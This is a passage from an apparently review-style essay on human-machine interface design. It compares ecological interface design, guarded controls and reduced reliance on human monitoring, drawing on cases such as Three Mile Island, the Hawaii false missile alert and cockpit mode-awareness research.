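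A case with worse consequences occurred at Three Mile Island, where operators used the water level in the pressuriser, a vessel connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, to judge how much coolant the whole circuit held. This method usually worked, but it became unreliable once the coolant began to boil and pockets of steam formed. The operators kept using it anyway. Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap, meaning a new situation in which people apply their normal rule but it no longer works.

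They drew up one design principle for each kind of behaviour:

1. To support skills, let operators act directly on the display, and arrange what it shows to match the way small movements combine into larger ones.
2. To support rules, give each constraint in the process its own consistent cue, so that the cue cannot mean one thing today and another tomorrow.
3. To support reasoning, put the abstraction hierarchy on the display, where it serves as a model of the process that operators do not have to hold in their heads.

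The overall aim is to avoid forcing people to reason when looking would do, while still supporting them when they have to reason.

### What EID says about where controls belong

Only the principle about skills, of the three, deals with controls. On the DURESS display, the operator adjusts a valve or heater by dragging a pointer along its scale, and switches a pump by clicking on its picture. A bar next to each valve's scale shows the flow through that valve. If the valve is blocked, the pointer is at "open" but the bar is empty, so the operator can see the fault where they acted. A similar flow bar beside the misleading panel light at Three Mile Island would have shown that the relief valve was stuck.

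Vicente and Rasmussen use music to explain the requirement about combining movements. A beginner reads and plays single notes, while a practised musician sees a group of notes as one pattern and plays it as one movement. A display should let operators combine single actions into groups in the same way. If shutting down the tank always means stopping the pump, closing the inlet and opening the drain, those three controls should form one visible group.

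EID prescribes what to show and how to couple it to action, and a control's position follows from the quantity it changes. Its three principles don't mention confirmations or scan paths, so EID differs from the advice to put critical controls on the scan path, and the two can conflict. A designer who followed EID alone might put "stop dosing" on a clear tank diagram that the operator, busy with deliveries, seldom opens. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that making information available does not guarantee that anyone will attend to it or interpret it correctly.

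They also admit that EID helps less with action than with perception. The DURESS display shows the mass balance, but the operator cannot command a gain of two litres a minute and has to set individual valves instead. To carry out such a command, the controller would have to translate it into valve settings without upsetting anything else, which is difficult when one valve affects both volume and temperature.

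Direct action on the display does not suit every setting. Vicente and Rasmussen recommended it "whenever possible", but van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, would change this to "whenever appropriate". They consider a solid stick and throttle better than a screen for flying by hand, especially in turbulence, and they want a fallback for any touchscreen control. The same reasoning supports a physical stop button for the dosing tank, because a frozen screen would disable an on-screen button.

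Their display for keeping aircraft apart shows that a display can be closely coupled to action without the pilot touching it. A conventional system calculates how near two aircraft will come and sounds an alert if the distance is too small. The ecological display draws the limit itself, as a wedge containing every combination of speed and heading that would bring the aircraft too close. The wedge starts as a set of unsafe relative velocities, $C$. Most pilots do not think in relative velocities, so the designers shifted it by the other aircraft's velocity $v_2$. The pilot's own velocity $v_1$ is then unsafe when

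$$v_1 \in C + v_2.$$

Pilots can now see the limit in terms of speed and heading, which they control directly, and can tell at once which changes would take them out of danger. The accuracy of the limit depends on the designer's assumptions about how the operator will act. An early version assumed that aircraft turn instantly, so a pilot who chose a heading just outside the wedge that marks the limit could still come into conflict after the turn. Later versions allowed for the time a normal turn takes.

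### Three numbers or one shape

Suppose a display for a leaking tank shows an inflow of 12.0, an outflow of 10.0 and a level change of +0.5. An operator could find the leak by subtracting the outflow and the level change from the inflow, but nothing on the display prompts them to, and they probably won't if they are in the middle of filling in a batch record.

The other display adapts the mass balance from DURESS, which Vicente and Rasmussen liken to a funnel. A bar across the top shows inflow and a bar across the bottom shows outflow. Both start at the same left-hand edge, and a line joins their right-hand ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should hold steady. When the top bar is longer, the line slants, and the amount of slant shows how fast the tank should fill. In DURESS, the operator compares this line with the movement of the level beside it. For the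 dosing tank, a designer could add a dashed line to show how fast the tank is actually filling.

In a tank with no faults, the dashed line lies on top of the solid one. With the leak, both lines start at 12 on the top bar, but the solid line runs down to 10 and the dashed line to 11.5, because an outflow of 11.5 would explain the measured gain of 0.5. The lines form a wedge with a base 1.5 units wide, which equals the missing flow. A drain left open or a faulty meter would also produce a wedge, so the operator can see that the balance is broken and by how much, but still has to find out why.

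With the three numbers, the designer could put "stop dosing" beside the inflow, the level or a warning, and would have to use the scan path to choose. On the shape, the control belongs with the part of the top bar that the dosing pump supplies. When the operator presses it, that part shrinks to nothing, so the operator can see in the same place whether the control worked.

Taken literally, this could produce a button that is too small. If the chemical makes up 0.2 of the 12 litres a minute and the bar is 12 cm long, the pump's part is 2 mm wide, and by Fitts's law a target that narrow is very slow to hit. The designer should draw a larger control next to it and join the two with a line. The bar also shows what the control cannot do. After the operator stops the dosing, 11.8 litres a minute still flow in and the tank still leaks, so someone has to close the water inlet as well.

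The wedge also shows operators the result of the subtraction, which they would otherwise have to calculate from the three numbers. A designer could instead display that result as a fourth number, labelled "unaccounted for: 1.5". Comparing the wedge with this fourth number would show whether operators benefit from seeing the balance as a shape or only from not having to do the subtraction. Vicente and Rasmussen's argument implies that the shape should help more than the fourth number, and that it should help most with faults for which nobody has written a warning.

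### Complaints about the method, and the replies

In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) discuss usability concerns and misconceptions that had arisen over 25 years of such work, including their own. They wanted designers to focus less on the label "ecological", which they expected to become redundant as supporting "productive thinking" became the main aim of display design. All three later worked with van Paassen on the vehicle paper, which discusses several of the complaints.

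EID is a process for analysing work, though it is sometimes mistaken for a style of graphics. The displays it produces need not resemble each other. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), an essay by one of the method's developers, rejects the question in its title for this reason. Its examples include a landing display based on an aircraft's energy, a display of cardiovascular risk for doctors, a military display comparing the strength of two forces, and DURESS. Funnels and polygons therefore do not make a display ecological if they correspond to no real constraint.

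The charge of clutter is harder to dismiss, because a method that requires designers to show every constraint relevant to the goals will fill a screen. The essay's reply is that details can sit inside larger patterns. The cardiovascular display shows a patient's total risk and, within it, how much each clinical value contributes, so a doctor can read either the whole or a part. This makes a full display easier to read but does not create more space. Van Paassen and colleagues acknowledge that displays "quickly become complex" when they show the effects of many possible actions, and report that the shapes on one of their own aircraft displays seemed too complicated to use. They limit the complexity by choosing which time span to support, such as the next few seconds or the whole flight, and by assuming that pilots turn in the customary way. Both remedies leave something out, so the designer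 has to decide which limits the operator can do without.

Designers of EID displays have mostly had experts in mind, which helps explain the belief that EID suits only experts but does not show that beginners cannot benefit. Vicente and Rasmussen intended the DURESS display for experienced, rigorously trained operators who used it every day. Van Paassen, Borst and Mulder (2017) point out that most evaluations since then have also used experts or trained participants, but suggest that visible constraints may change how novices learn a task. Researchers have begun to study this, for example by training 16 novices in simplified air traffic control (*Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*). Vicente and Rasmussen thought that a display could teach people how a process behaves, but that operators would still need instruction, above all for faults they had never experienced.

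Van Paassen and colleagues say that some critics misunderstand the preference for skills and rules as meaning that operators should not have to think. The wedge on the aircraft display is meant to help pilots understand the conflict. If pilots only needed to pick a heading outside the wedge, a simpler system that announced a safe heading would work equally well. In the team's experiments, pilots seldom acted on the wedge immediately. That is reassuring about their understanding, but a display that encourages study has a drawback when seconds count.

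A more serious concern is that the display may omit a property that a fault makes important. The studies by Hollnagel and Fischhoff suggest that operators will overlook such a property, and Vicente and Rasmussen accept that operators "have to trust the designer", who has decided in advance which properties to show. Vicente and Rasmussen answer that the laws of conservation hold whatever has gone wrong, so a display based on them still gives operators something to work with. This is persuasive for a leak, which must show up in the mass balance if the meters are right. The display offers less protection when a meter fails, because it then shows a false picture that looks just as convincing.

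Designers also have to fit new displays into old workplaces. Vicente thought EID could support a fresh start, but cockpits have little spare space, and pilots and regulators already know the existing instruments. Van Paassen and colleagues advise designers to look first for an existing display they can add the constraints to. They built their energy display on top of a picture of the flight path that could itself replace the main flight display. This puts the limits of safe operation where pilots already look, so it is consistent with both EID and the case for placement on the scan path.

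### Work that depends on people's intentions

A mass balance holds regardless of what anyone wants, but the operator's delivery schedule depends on what customers decide. If a customer moves Thursday's delivery to Friday, no physical relationship breaks, and no diagram of the lorries and their loads could have revealed the change of mind. Bennett and Flach (2019), in a review also called *Ecological Interface Design*, distinguish law-driven work, such as process control, from intent-driven work, such as searching for information. They judge EID "remarkably successful" at improving performance in law-driven work but find that researchers have largely ignored intent-driven work. EID's value there is therefore mostly untested rather than disproved.

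Vicente and Rasmussen were optimistic that ecological interface design (EID) could work beyond industrial processes. They wrote that, in principle, any constraints will do, provided that the designer can describe them. They mentioned that users liked a library search system built on similar ideas, but did not regard this as enough to settle the question. Much work falls between the two extremes. *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (2025) applies EID to a collection of software tools for data analysis, including a graph-drawing tool whose constraints come from a "grammar of graphics". People invented that grammar, but once it is fixed, a display can show it as reliably as a physical law. In air traffic, physics limits how fast an aircraft can turn, and the pilot's intentions determine whether it will.

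Generative AI, which produces text or program code on request, also combines fixed rules with human intentions. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) propose EID as one remedy for people's difficulty in checking its output. For programming assistants, they suggest showing which files the assistant used and how proposed code affects the rest of the program. They would also let programmers view suggestions at several levels, from an outline of the plan to the finished code, much as the abstraction hierarchy describes a plant. They have not tested these ideas.

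Part of the proposal departs from EID as its developers describe it. Simkute and colleagues want AI systems to behave consistently with users' existing mental models and preferences, whereas the 2018 essay argues that the display should shape mental models instead of matching them. Most pilots, for instance, doubted that the energy-based landing display would help, and its designers had taken the idea from engineers' work on autopilots, not from interviews with pilots. For a programmer supervising an AI assistant, the equivalent would be a display of what the code depends on, even where that contradicts what the programmer believes.

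*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) addresses a related problem in fields such as healthcare and law, where oversight often amounts to a single review step or a nominal approval screen that shows little of what the system is doing. Under EID, designers would start with the constraints the system must stay within. Some of these are as definite as a mass balance. If an AI agent may spend £500 and has committed £480, a display can show the remaining £20 and mark any purchase that would exceed it. Whether the person would want the purchase depends on their intentions, so the display can show relevant facts but cannot show the answer as a limit.

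## The cases for guarded controls and for relying less on monitoring

Placing a control on the operator's scan path and displaying the limits of safe operation both make it easier to see what to do. Some designers object that a control within easy sight and reach is also easy to operate by mistake, so they would make hazardous actions require deliberate effort. Others doubt that anyone can properly monitor a system that almost never fails, wherever the warning appears, so they would rely less on human monitoring.

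### Slips, mistakes and what a guard can stop

The case for guards depends on the difference between slips, in which a person intends the right action but performs the wrong one, and mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. The psychologist Donald Norman argued in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* that many features of existing systems encourage slips, and he used a classification of slips to find ways to reduce them.

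Layout affects some kinds of slips. Teaching slides from Georgia Tech (2007) describe a "description error", in which the intended action resembles another, typically when the person is distracted and the two are close together. Confusing the B-17's gear and flap levers is an example. The slides also list mode errors, such as deleting a file while in the wrong directory. In a capture error, a frequent sequence of actions replaces a rarer one. Calvin University gives the example of leaving home for somewhere else and finding yourself walking to school. An operator who has pressed "continue" before each of the last 200 batches may press it before the next, even after deciding to refuse.

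Designers have five main ways to make a wrong action harder or less harmful.

| Measure | In the dosing tank | What it prevents | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | A lid, or an on-screen slider, over "continue" | Knocks and stray touches | Anyone who means to press it |
| Separation | "Continue" on the far side of the screen from "stop dosing" | Reaching for one and hitting the other | Capture errors and mistakes |
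| Two-step activation | Select the batch, then press "start batch 14" | Single careless presses | Two steps that have become one habit |
| Interlock | The pump cannot start while the sensor and the pump total disagree | Any start in that condition, slip or mistake | Conditions the designer did not foresee |
| Reversible action | The dose waits in a small vessel for a minute before entering the tank | Lasting harm from an error that someone spots in time | Errors that nobody spots |

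Covers, separation and two-step activation mainly prevent slips. An operator who wrongly believes that the tank needs more chemical will lift the lid, cross the screen and complete both steps. An interlock can also stop that operator, because it responds to the state of the plant, not the operator's intention. It is an example of what Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things*, calls constraints that force the desired behaviour.

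Interlocks can also block an unusual action that an emergency requires. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) advised designers to check the effects of an operator's actions rather than their order, except where the process demands a particular sequence. An interlock that checks the chemical concentration lets the operator reach a safe level by any route, while one that requires "close inlet, then stop pump" allows only that sequence.

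Making actions reversible helps only if the operator learns of the error in time. Bainbridge noted that people controlling a process by hand often get enough feedback to correct their errors within seconds, but that people setting up automatic equipment make the same kinds of errors without that feedback. A holding vessel for the tank's chemical would therefore need a display showing what the vessel contains and where the contents are about to go.

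### Why "stop" should be easy and "continue" should not

When an operator mishandles a guard, the command is not carried out, which is safe for "continue" but dangerous for "stop dosing". If a hurried operator completes each step of a control correctly 98 times in 100, a one-step stop fails 2 times in 100 and a two-step stop about 4 times. Adding a step to "continue" also roughly doubles the failures, but each one only delays a batch.

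A wrong "continue" is also harder to reverse than a needless stop, because the operator can restart the pump but nobody can easily get the chemical back out of the water. The action that is harder to undo should therefore take more effort to trigger, even when that action is a stop, as when a pilot shuts down an engine in flight.

A stop control can have some protection and still be easy to use. For example, a raised collar around a physical stop button keeps elbows off it without adding a step. A guard that makes "continue" take two movements to operate can still leave it in plain view on the operator's scan path.

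### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) is a report to the state on what went wrong. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

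The night shift supervisor ran an unannounced drill as the day shift took over. It began with a recorded message that opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the words "this is not a drill", taken from the script for a real attack. An officer on the day shift opened a drop-down menu that listed live and test alerts together. According to Oliveira, "Test missile alert" would have gone only to the agency, while "Missile alert" went to the public. The officer chose "Missile alert" and clicked "yes" when the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

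All the conditions for a slip were present. The two options had similar names and shared a menu, and both led to the same prompt, which did not show the text of the message. Staff had practised the checklist 26 times. In these drills they simulated the sirens and the calls to the counties but actually operated the alert software, so sending a live alert differed from a familiar routine by one menu item.

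The officer's written statement points to a mistake instead. The officer reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believing the attack was real. Wiley could not fully assess this because the officer refused an interview, but observed that the officer had correctly recalled a phrase from the recording. The FCC's final report accepted that the officer believed in the threat, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) also describes the alert as a mistake from the officer's point of view, sent with software that could easily have led to slips.

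Which guard would have worked depends on whether the officer made a slip or believed a missile was coming. Oliveira recommended that the prompt name the action, as in "Are you sure you want to send a 'Real World Ballistic Missile Alert'?" That could catch a slip, but an officer who believed a missile was coming would have clicked "yes". McGinnis (2018) concluded in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC testimony to the US Senate, that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because nobody else on duty thought the attack was real.

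A second approval takes time that a real attack might not allow. The agency's checklist gave staff five minutes for the alert and five other tasks, so a 30-second approval would use a tenth of the available time. A second approval also helps only if the second officer checks the message. The agency decided to require two officers for every alert and every test, so most of their approvals will be for harmless messages, and they can start approving out of habit without checking.

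The official correction took 38 minutes. At 8:12, five minutes after the alert, the agency cancelled it, which stopped further retransmission but did not inform the public. It announced the error on social media at 8:20. Staff met at 8:27, 20 minutes after the alert, to discuss a correction through the alert systems. After consulting the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), they began writing it at 8:31 and sent it 14 minutes later, at 8:45. Raising the alarm had taken one menu choice and one click, so the agency had made an alert much easier to send than to correct.

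| | Interface causes | Procedural causes |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the alert | Live and test alerts in one menu, under one login; the same vague prompt for both; no message text in the prompt | An unannounced drill at a shift change; real-attack wording in the recording; a misunderstanding that left the day shift unsupervised; no second approval |
| Correcting it | No ready-made "false alarm" message; a cancel function that did not inform the public | No plan for a false alert; a mistaken belief that the agency had to consult FEMA |

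If the officer's account is right, the procedures produced the false belief and the interface gave the officer no reason to doubt it. Wiley found that other agencies commonly keep live alerts behind a separate login or in a separate application, and that some software marks the test environment with colours or watermarks. A separate login might not have changed the officer's mind, but it would have given colleagues a little longer to notice. They instead learned of the alert when the officer's own phone sounded.

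The agency dismissed the officer. Colleagues told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. Discussing other failures, Norman has warned that blaming the operator leaves the error-prone situation in place. In this case, the agency also changed the situation by adding a correction template and asking its supplier to separate testing from live alerts.

### The job that automation leaves behind

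Guarded controls depend on an operator who is paying attention when a decision is needed. Bainbridge's paper explains why the operator may not be. She wrote that designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to check the automation and take over when it fails. Operators must also do the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate.

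The operator's remaining tasks, taking over from the computer and checking its decisions, are harder than they look. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may make the process swing back and forth around its target. Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge reported that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has spent the morning on delivery schedules must take over without that preparation. Checking the computer's decisions may be impossible, because it works faster and considers more variables than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, although the designer may have chosen a computer because human judgement was not good enough.

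Bainbridge doubted that displays would solve this. A designer can show the correct values beside the actual ones, but operators will not watch them if the automation hardly ever fails. A computer that has the correct values can also make the comparison itself. Plants have tried to keep operators attentive by having them write a log, but, she observed, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A designer who puts the tank's warning at the top of the batch record therefore cannot count on the operator to read it while copying down the pump speed.

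She was more tentative in objecting to displays that make a process easy to grasp. She speculated that operators might learn less about a plant from them, because people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means, but she accepted that such displays support fast reactions. She also warned that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If the tank leaks and a controller opens the inlet further, the level looks normal until the inlet is fully open. An ecological interface would still reveal the leak through the mass balance.

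*Ironies of Automation* is more than 40 years old, but a 2017 reassessment, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, concluded that its concerns are just as relevant to self-driving vehicles.

### Why attention fades

Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Her evidence came from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whom the British Air Force asked in 1943 to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his experiment, in which observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that, a decline called the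 vigilance decrement.

Researchers still disagree about its cause. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two, using the hit rate $H$ (the share of signals reported) and the false-alarm rate $F$ (the share of non-signals reported):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

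The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the observer distinguishes signals from noise, and the criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence they need before reporting a signal. In the invented example below, the observer detects 69% of signals at the end of the watch in both cases, but for different reasons.

| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
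|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| End, if the observer has become more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| End, if signals have become harder to distinguish | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

A supervisor could encourage a cautious observer to report doubtful signals, but an observer who has lost sensitivity needs a clearer signal. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that a loss of sensitivity is not consistently the cause of missed signals. A rebuttal, *A Critical Examination Of The Research And Theoretical Underpinnings*, accused them of misinterpreting earlier work. Hemmerich and colleagues review more recent studies that also measured lapses, moments when the observer is not attending at all. One found greater caution, lower sensitivity and more lapses, but later studies using the same method confirmed only the changes in caution and lapses. During a lapse, neither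 encouragement nor a slightly clearer signal is likely to help.

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker make a strong case for relying less on monitoring in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (2026). They cite a review that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. Experience changed the decline among lifeguards but did not remove it. They suggest that attention may have a biological limit that training and better interfaces cannot raise, though they call this an open question. They acknowledge that laboratory results do not always carry over to real work, where experienced operators can sometimes compensate.

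Time on task explains a smaller share of all variation in performance than their effect sizes, which are above 0.70. They interpret these values as showing that it explains most of the variation, but the measure, partial eta squared, leaves out variation that other factors explain, including stable differences between people.

The tank's operator has other work to do, so automation complacency describes the situation better than staring at a clock hand does. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not cure it. In their account, an operator who has seen the automation work well moves attention to other tasks, nothing bad happens, and the habit grows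 stronger. They linked this to automation bias, which can lead people to miss a problem or follow wrong advice. Sometimes people look at information that contradicts the automation and do not take it in, and better placement would not prevent that failure.

The psychologist Neville Moray had objected that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often they ought to look. A simple model shows what this involves. Let each check cost $c_k$, let faults occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and let each hour of an unnoticed fault cost $h$. With $T$ hours between checks, a fault lasts $T/2$ hours on average before the operator finds it, so the hourly cost is

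$$\frac{c_k}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \quad\text{which is lowest when}\quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c_k}{\lambda h}}.$$

If an hour of an unnoticed fault costs 200 times as much as a check, and a fault occurs every 100 hours, the operator should check once an hour. If the plant improves so that a fault occurs every 10,000 hours, the operator should check every 10 hours, and the average fault goes unnoticed for 5 hours instead of 30 minutes. Moray's objection may therefore clear many operators of blame, but it strengthens the case against relying on them, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly will be slow to find a fault in a very reliable system.

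Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, challenge the idea that human variability is mainly a weakness to design around. They argue that systems mostly work because people adapt to conditions that designers failed to imagine. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams whose new monitoring equipment did not suit the rapid changes in blood pressure they had to follow. Technicians fixed the layout themselves before each operation by assigning and labelling the channels and calling up a particular window, and staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. This counts against a design that leaves users nothing to adjust, but it does not refute the evidence on vigilance, since people can be inventive and still miss a rare signal.

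### Tasks, safe states and time

If people cannot monitor reliably, designers can give them other tasks. Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where manual control is impractical. She advised against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the automation. Sharpe and colleagues propose testing planned task rotation, automation that adapts to the operator, and monitoring of the operator's state against attempts to improve attention. They consider the matter more urgent now that AI tools in radiology and intensive care have people checking a machine's findings instead of looking for problems themselves.

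Bainbridge advised automating shutdown where it is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. For the dosing tank, a separate device could shut off the chemical when the concentration passes a limit. The device would need its own sensor, because if it shared the controller's sensor and that sensor stuck, both would fail.

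Designers can also give the operator longer to respond. If the tank can safely take 6 litres too much chemical and a faulty pump adds 0.2 litres a minute, the operator has 30 minutes. Halving the pump's maximum flow gives them an hour. Under the simple scanning formula used earlier, an operator who directs 2% of fixations to a warning has a 74% chance of missing it in 7.5 seconds, but only a 9% chance in a minute. Here the extra time helps more than moving the warning to a place that gets 10% of fixations, where the chance of missing it in 7.5 seconds is 21%. But complacency reduces the share of fixations the warning gets. If that share falls to 0.2%, the chance of missing the warning for a whole minute rises to 79%.

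### When the automatic protection fails

Automatic protection also fails, and then someone has to step in with less practice and less warning than before. Bainbridge recognized that because people cannot watch for rare faults, an alarm has to do it, which "raises the question of who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". She recommended "alarms on alarms" where necessary, but those can fail too.

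Protection can even cause danger. In two fatal accidents, software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. Hollnagel and Dekker point out that the software was meant to make the aircraft behave like earlier 737s, and that nobody had told the pilots it existed. The pilots could not have prepared for its failure, and they could not have worked out what it was doing by watching the usual instruments more closely.

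This reply shows that operators still need good displays, but it does not refute the case for automatic protection. Suppose the tank's separate shut-off device fails once in every 100 times that the plant needs it, independently of the operator. In the earlier calculation, an operator with a well-placed warning stopped about 68 of every 100 bad doses, so 32 got through. With the device as well, about 1 in 300 would get through. If the operator then came to rely on the device and stopped only 22 in 100, about 1 in 130 would get through, which is still far fewer than 32 in 100. The case for automatic protection is weaker when a needless shutdown is dangerous, as in an aircraft, or when the device and the controller can fail for the same reason.

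### Four questions that divide the views

1. **Do operators notice a signal that appears where they already look?** Those who favour placement on the scan path expect most misses to disappear. Parasuraman and Manzey's account suggests that some will remain, because people can look at a signal without taking it in.
2. **Do better layouts and displays reduce errors?** Supporters of ecological interface design expect better diagnosis, above all of unforeseen faults. Supporters of guards expect fewer wrong actions when those actions take more effort, even if nothing on the display moves.
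3. **Do people still think about a confirmation they have seen hundreds of times?** If they do not, two-step activation and second approvals will give much less protection than they promise.
4. **What happens when time is short?** A guard uses up seconds, and a display of limits may take time to study. A warning on the scan path should save time, but those who would rely less on monitoring expect that in a fast enough failure no display will help, and that the machine will have to act by itself.

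## Do operators notice what is placed in front of them?

Boeing 777 pilots check what the autopilot is doing by reading a row of abbreviations at the top of the main flight display. "SPD", for example, means that the automatic throttle is controlling the airspeed. The display highlights a new mode for ten seconds, after which it looks like the rest of the text. Pilots learn to scan the airspeed, altitude and heading, so they can easily miss a change in the row above. In one eye-tracking study, crews never looked at almost 40% of mode changes. In 2013, the crew of a 777 approaching San Francisco missed several mode changes, and the aircraft hit the sea wall short of the runway.

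In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) tested showing mode changes where pilots already look. Twenty participants, with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience, watched replays of a landing at London Gatwick. One version showed mode changes only as text, while the other also put green borders around the flight data that the automation was controlling. Participants called out an average of 4.8 changes with the borders and 3.5 without them. The replay contained six changes to individual abbreviations, so if each counted once, the averages correspond to 80% and 58%.

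The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.023, but their t statistic of 5.64 with 19 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value far below 0.001. The means and the standard error are consistent with the t statistic, so the reported p-value is probably a misprint.

The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the borders changed both placement and salience. They signalled mode changes beside numbers that pilots already read, and they also added a coloured shape that appeared and disappeared. The experiment did not test a flashing border around the old text field, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

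The task also favoured the borders. Participants had to call out every 10-knot change in airspeed and every 100-foot change in altitude, which kept their eyes on the numbers inside the borders. They also knew to expect mode changes and report each one. The instructions stressed noticing a change over understanding it, and nobody had to fly the aircraft or correct anything. The experiment therefore supports placement on the scan path only as a way to help people notice a signal they are already looking for.

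### Rare events outside the window and on the panel

Operators are rarely told to look for real faults. In *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled 35 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators met a rare event, such as an engine failure or another aircraft on the runway. They used this meta-analysis to test N-SEEV, their model of noticing. They divided the total number of events pilots detected by the total number they experienced, so larger studies counted for more. Three comparisons had enough data to give clear results.

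| What differed | Higher miss rate | Lower miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event appeared | Outside the window: 0.55 | On the instrument panel: 0.19 |
| The display in use, for surprising events outside | With a highway-in-the-sky: 0.55 | Without one: 0.26 |
| How surprising the event was, for events outside | Truly surprising: 0.50 | Merely unexpected: 0.23 |

A truly surprising event might come on the last landing of an experiment in which nothing had gone wrong before, while an unexpected one might follow an earlier failure of a different system. One previous failure of any kind seems to have made pilots much more watchful, which is consistent with the role of expectancy in SEEV.

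In the figures reported by Wickens and colleagues, pilots missed events outside the window almost three times as often as events on the panel, which looks like strong evidence that position matters. However, their closing summary says the opposite, referring to "the general advantage of detecting rare events in the forward view". The text of the results section agrees with the figures, so the mistake is probably in the summary.

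The size of the effect is also in doubt. Wickens and colleagues write that they compared locations using merely unexpected events, and in that comparison pilots missed 55% of events outside the window and 19% of those on the panel. But when they compared events by how surprising they were, pilots missed only 23% of the merely unexpected events outside the window. They may have pooled different studies for the two comparisons. If 23% were the right figure to compare with the panel's 19%, location would hardly matter.

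Even a reliable difference would not show that placement caused it, because an aircraft rolling onto a runway and a failure message on an instrument also differ in size, contrast, duration and meaning. The comparison does count against the simple claim that operators will notice whatever is placed on their scan path. Captains look mainly through the front window during a landing, so events there are about as close to the scan path as possible, yet pilots in these studies missed many of them.

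The N-SEEV model gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of placement, but it is only a prediction. Wickens and colleagues used it to simulate pilots flying very close to a parallel aircraft and monitoring it on the navigation display. The model predicts that pilots would miss 29% of surprising, inconspicuous events on that display and 58% on the separate display for engine data and crew alerts. By this estimate, showing such events where pilots are already looking would halve the misses but not eliminate them.

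### Attentional tunnelling

A highway-in-the-sky display shows the planned route on the instrument panel as a tunnel, and the pilot keeps the aircraft inside it. In the meta-analysis, pilots who used one missed about twice as many surprising events outside the window. This is attentional tunnelling, which means focusing on one display or task for so long that important events elsewhere go unnoticed. The tunnel display guides the pilot continuously, and every small drift needs another correction, so the pilot always has a reason to look back at it.

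Ordinary scanning may account for much of the effect. Wickens and colleagues simulated the highway in N-SEEV only by setting its display to change often and to have high importance. The simulated gaze then went to that display more often and to the window less often. An emergency can also draw gaze away from the window. The model predicts that pilots using a cockpit display to keep their own distance from other traffic will miss 62% of surprising events outside, and 83% if they are also managing an engine failure.

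A designer might try to prevent this with a head-up display, which projects flight data onto a transparent screen so that the pilot can see the data and the runway without looking down. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) reviews tests of this approach. In an early NASA experiment, two of eight pilots never noticed an aircraft taxiing onto their runway, and responses were slower with the head-up display than with a conventional panel. The two displays had different formats, so Wickens and Long repeated the comparison with identical symbols in both positions. Pilots still responded more slowly to the unexpected aircraft when the symbols were head-up.

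The comparison by Wickens and Long comes closer to isolating placement than the green borders do, because the symbols stayed the same. Its result suggests that people can miss one of two things even when both are close together in the field of view. Later work suggests that this problem arises only with truly unexpected events, and that it is smaller when the symbols line up with the real object, as when an outline sits on the runway. The pilot then has one thing to attend to instead of two overlapping ones.

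De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard examined the same problem on a closed road, using eye-tracking glasses. Twenty-four drivers followed another car at 35 miles an hour while reading text messages aloud from a head-up display. They also had to report the lead car's brake light, a child-sized mannequin or a small grey target beside the road. With no text to read, they missed or were late to report 5 of 144 events. The number rose to 14 with one-line messages, 19 with two lines and 22 with three.

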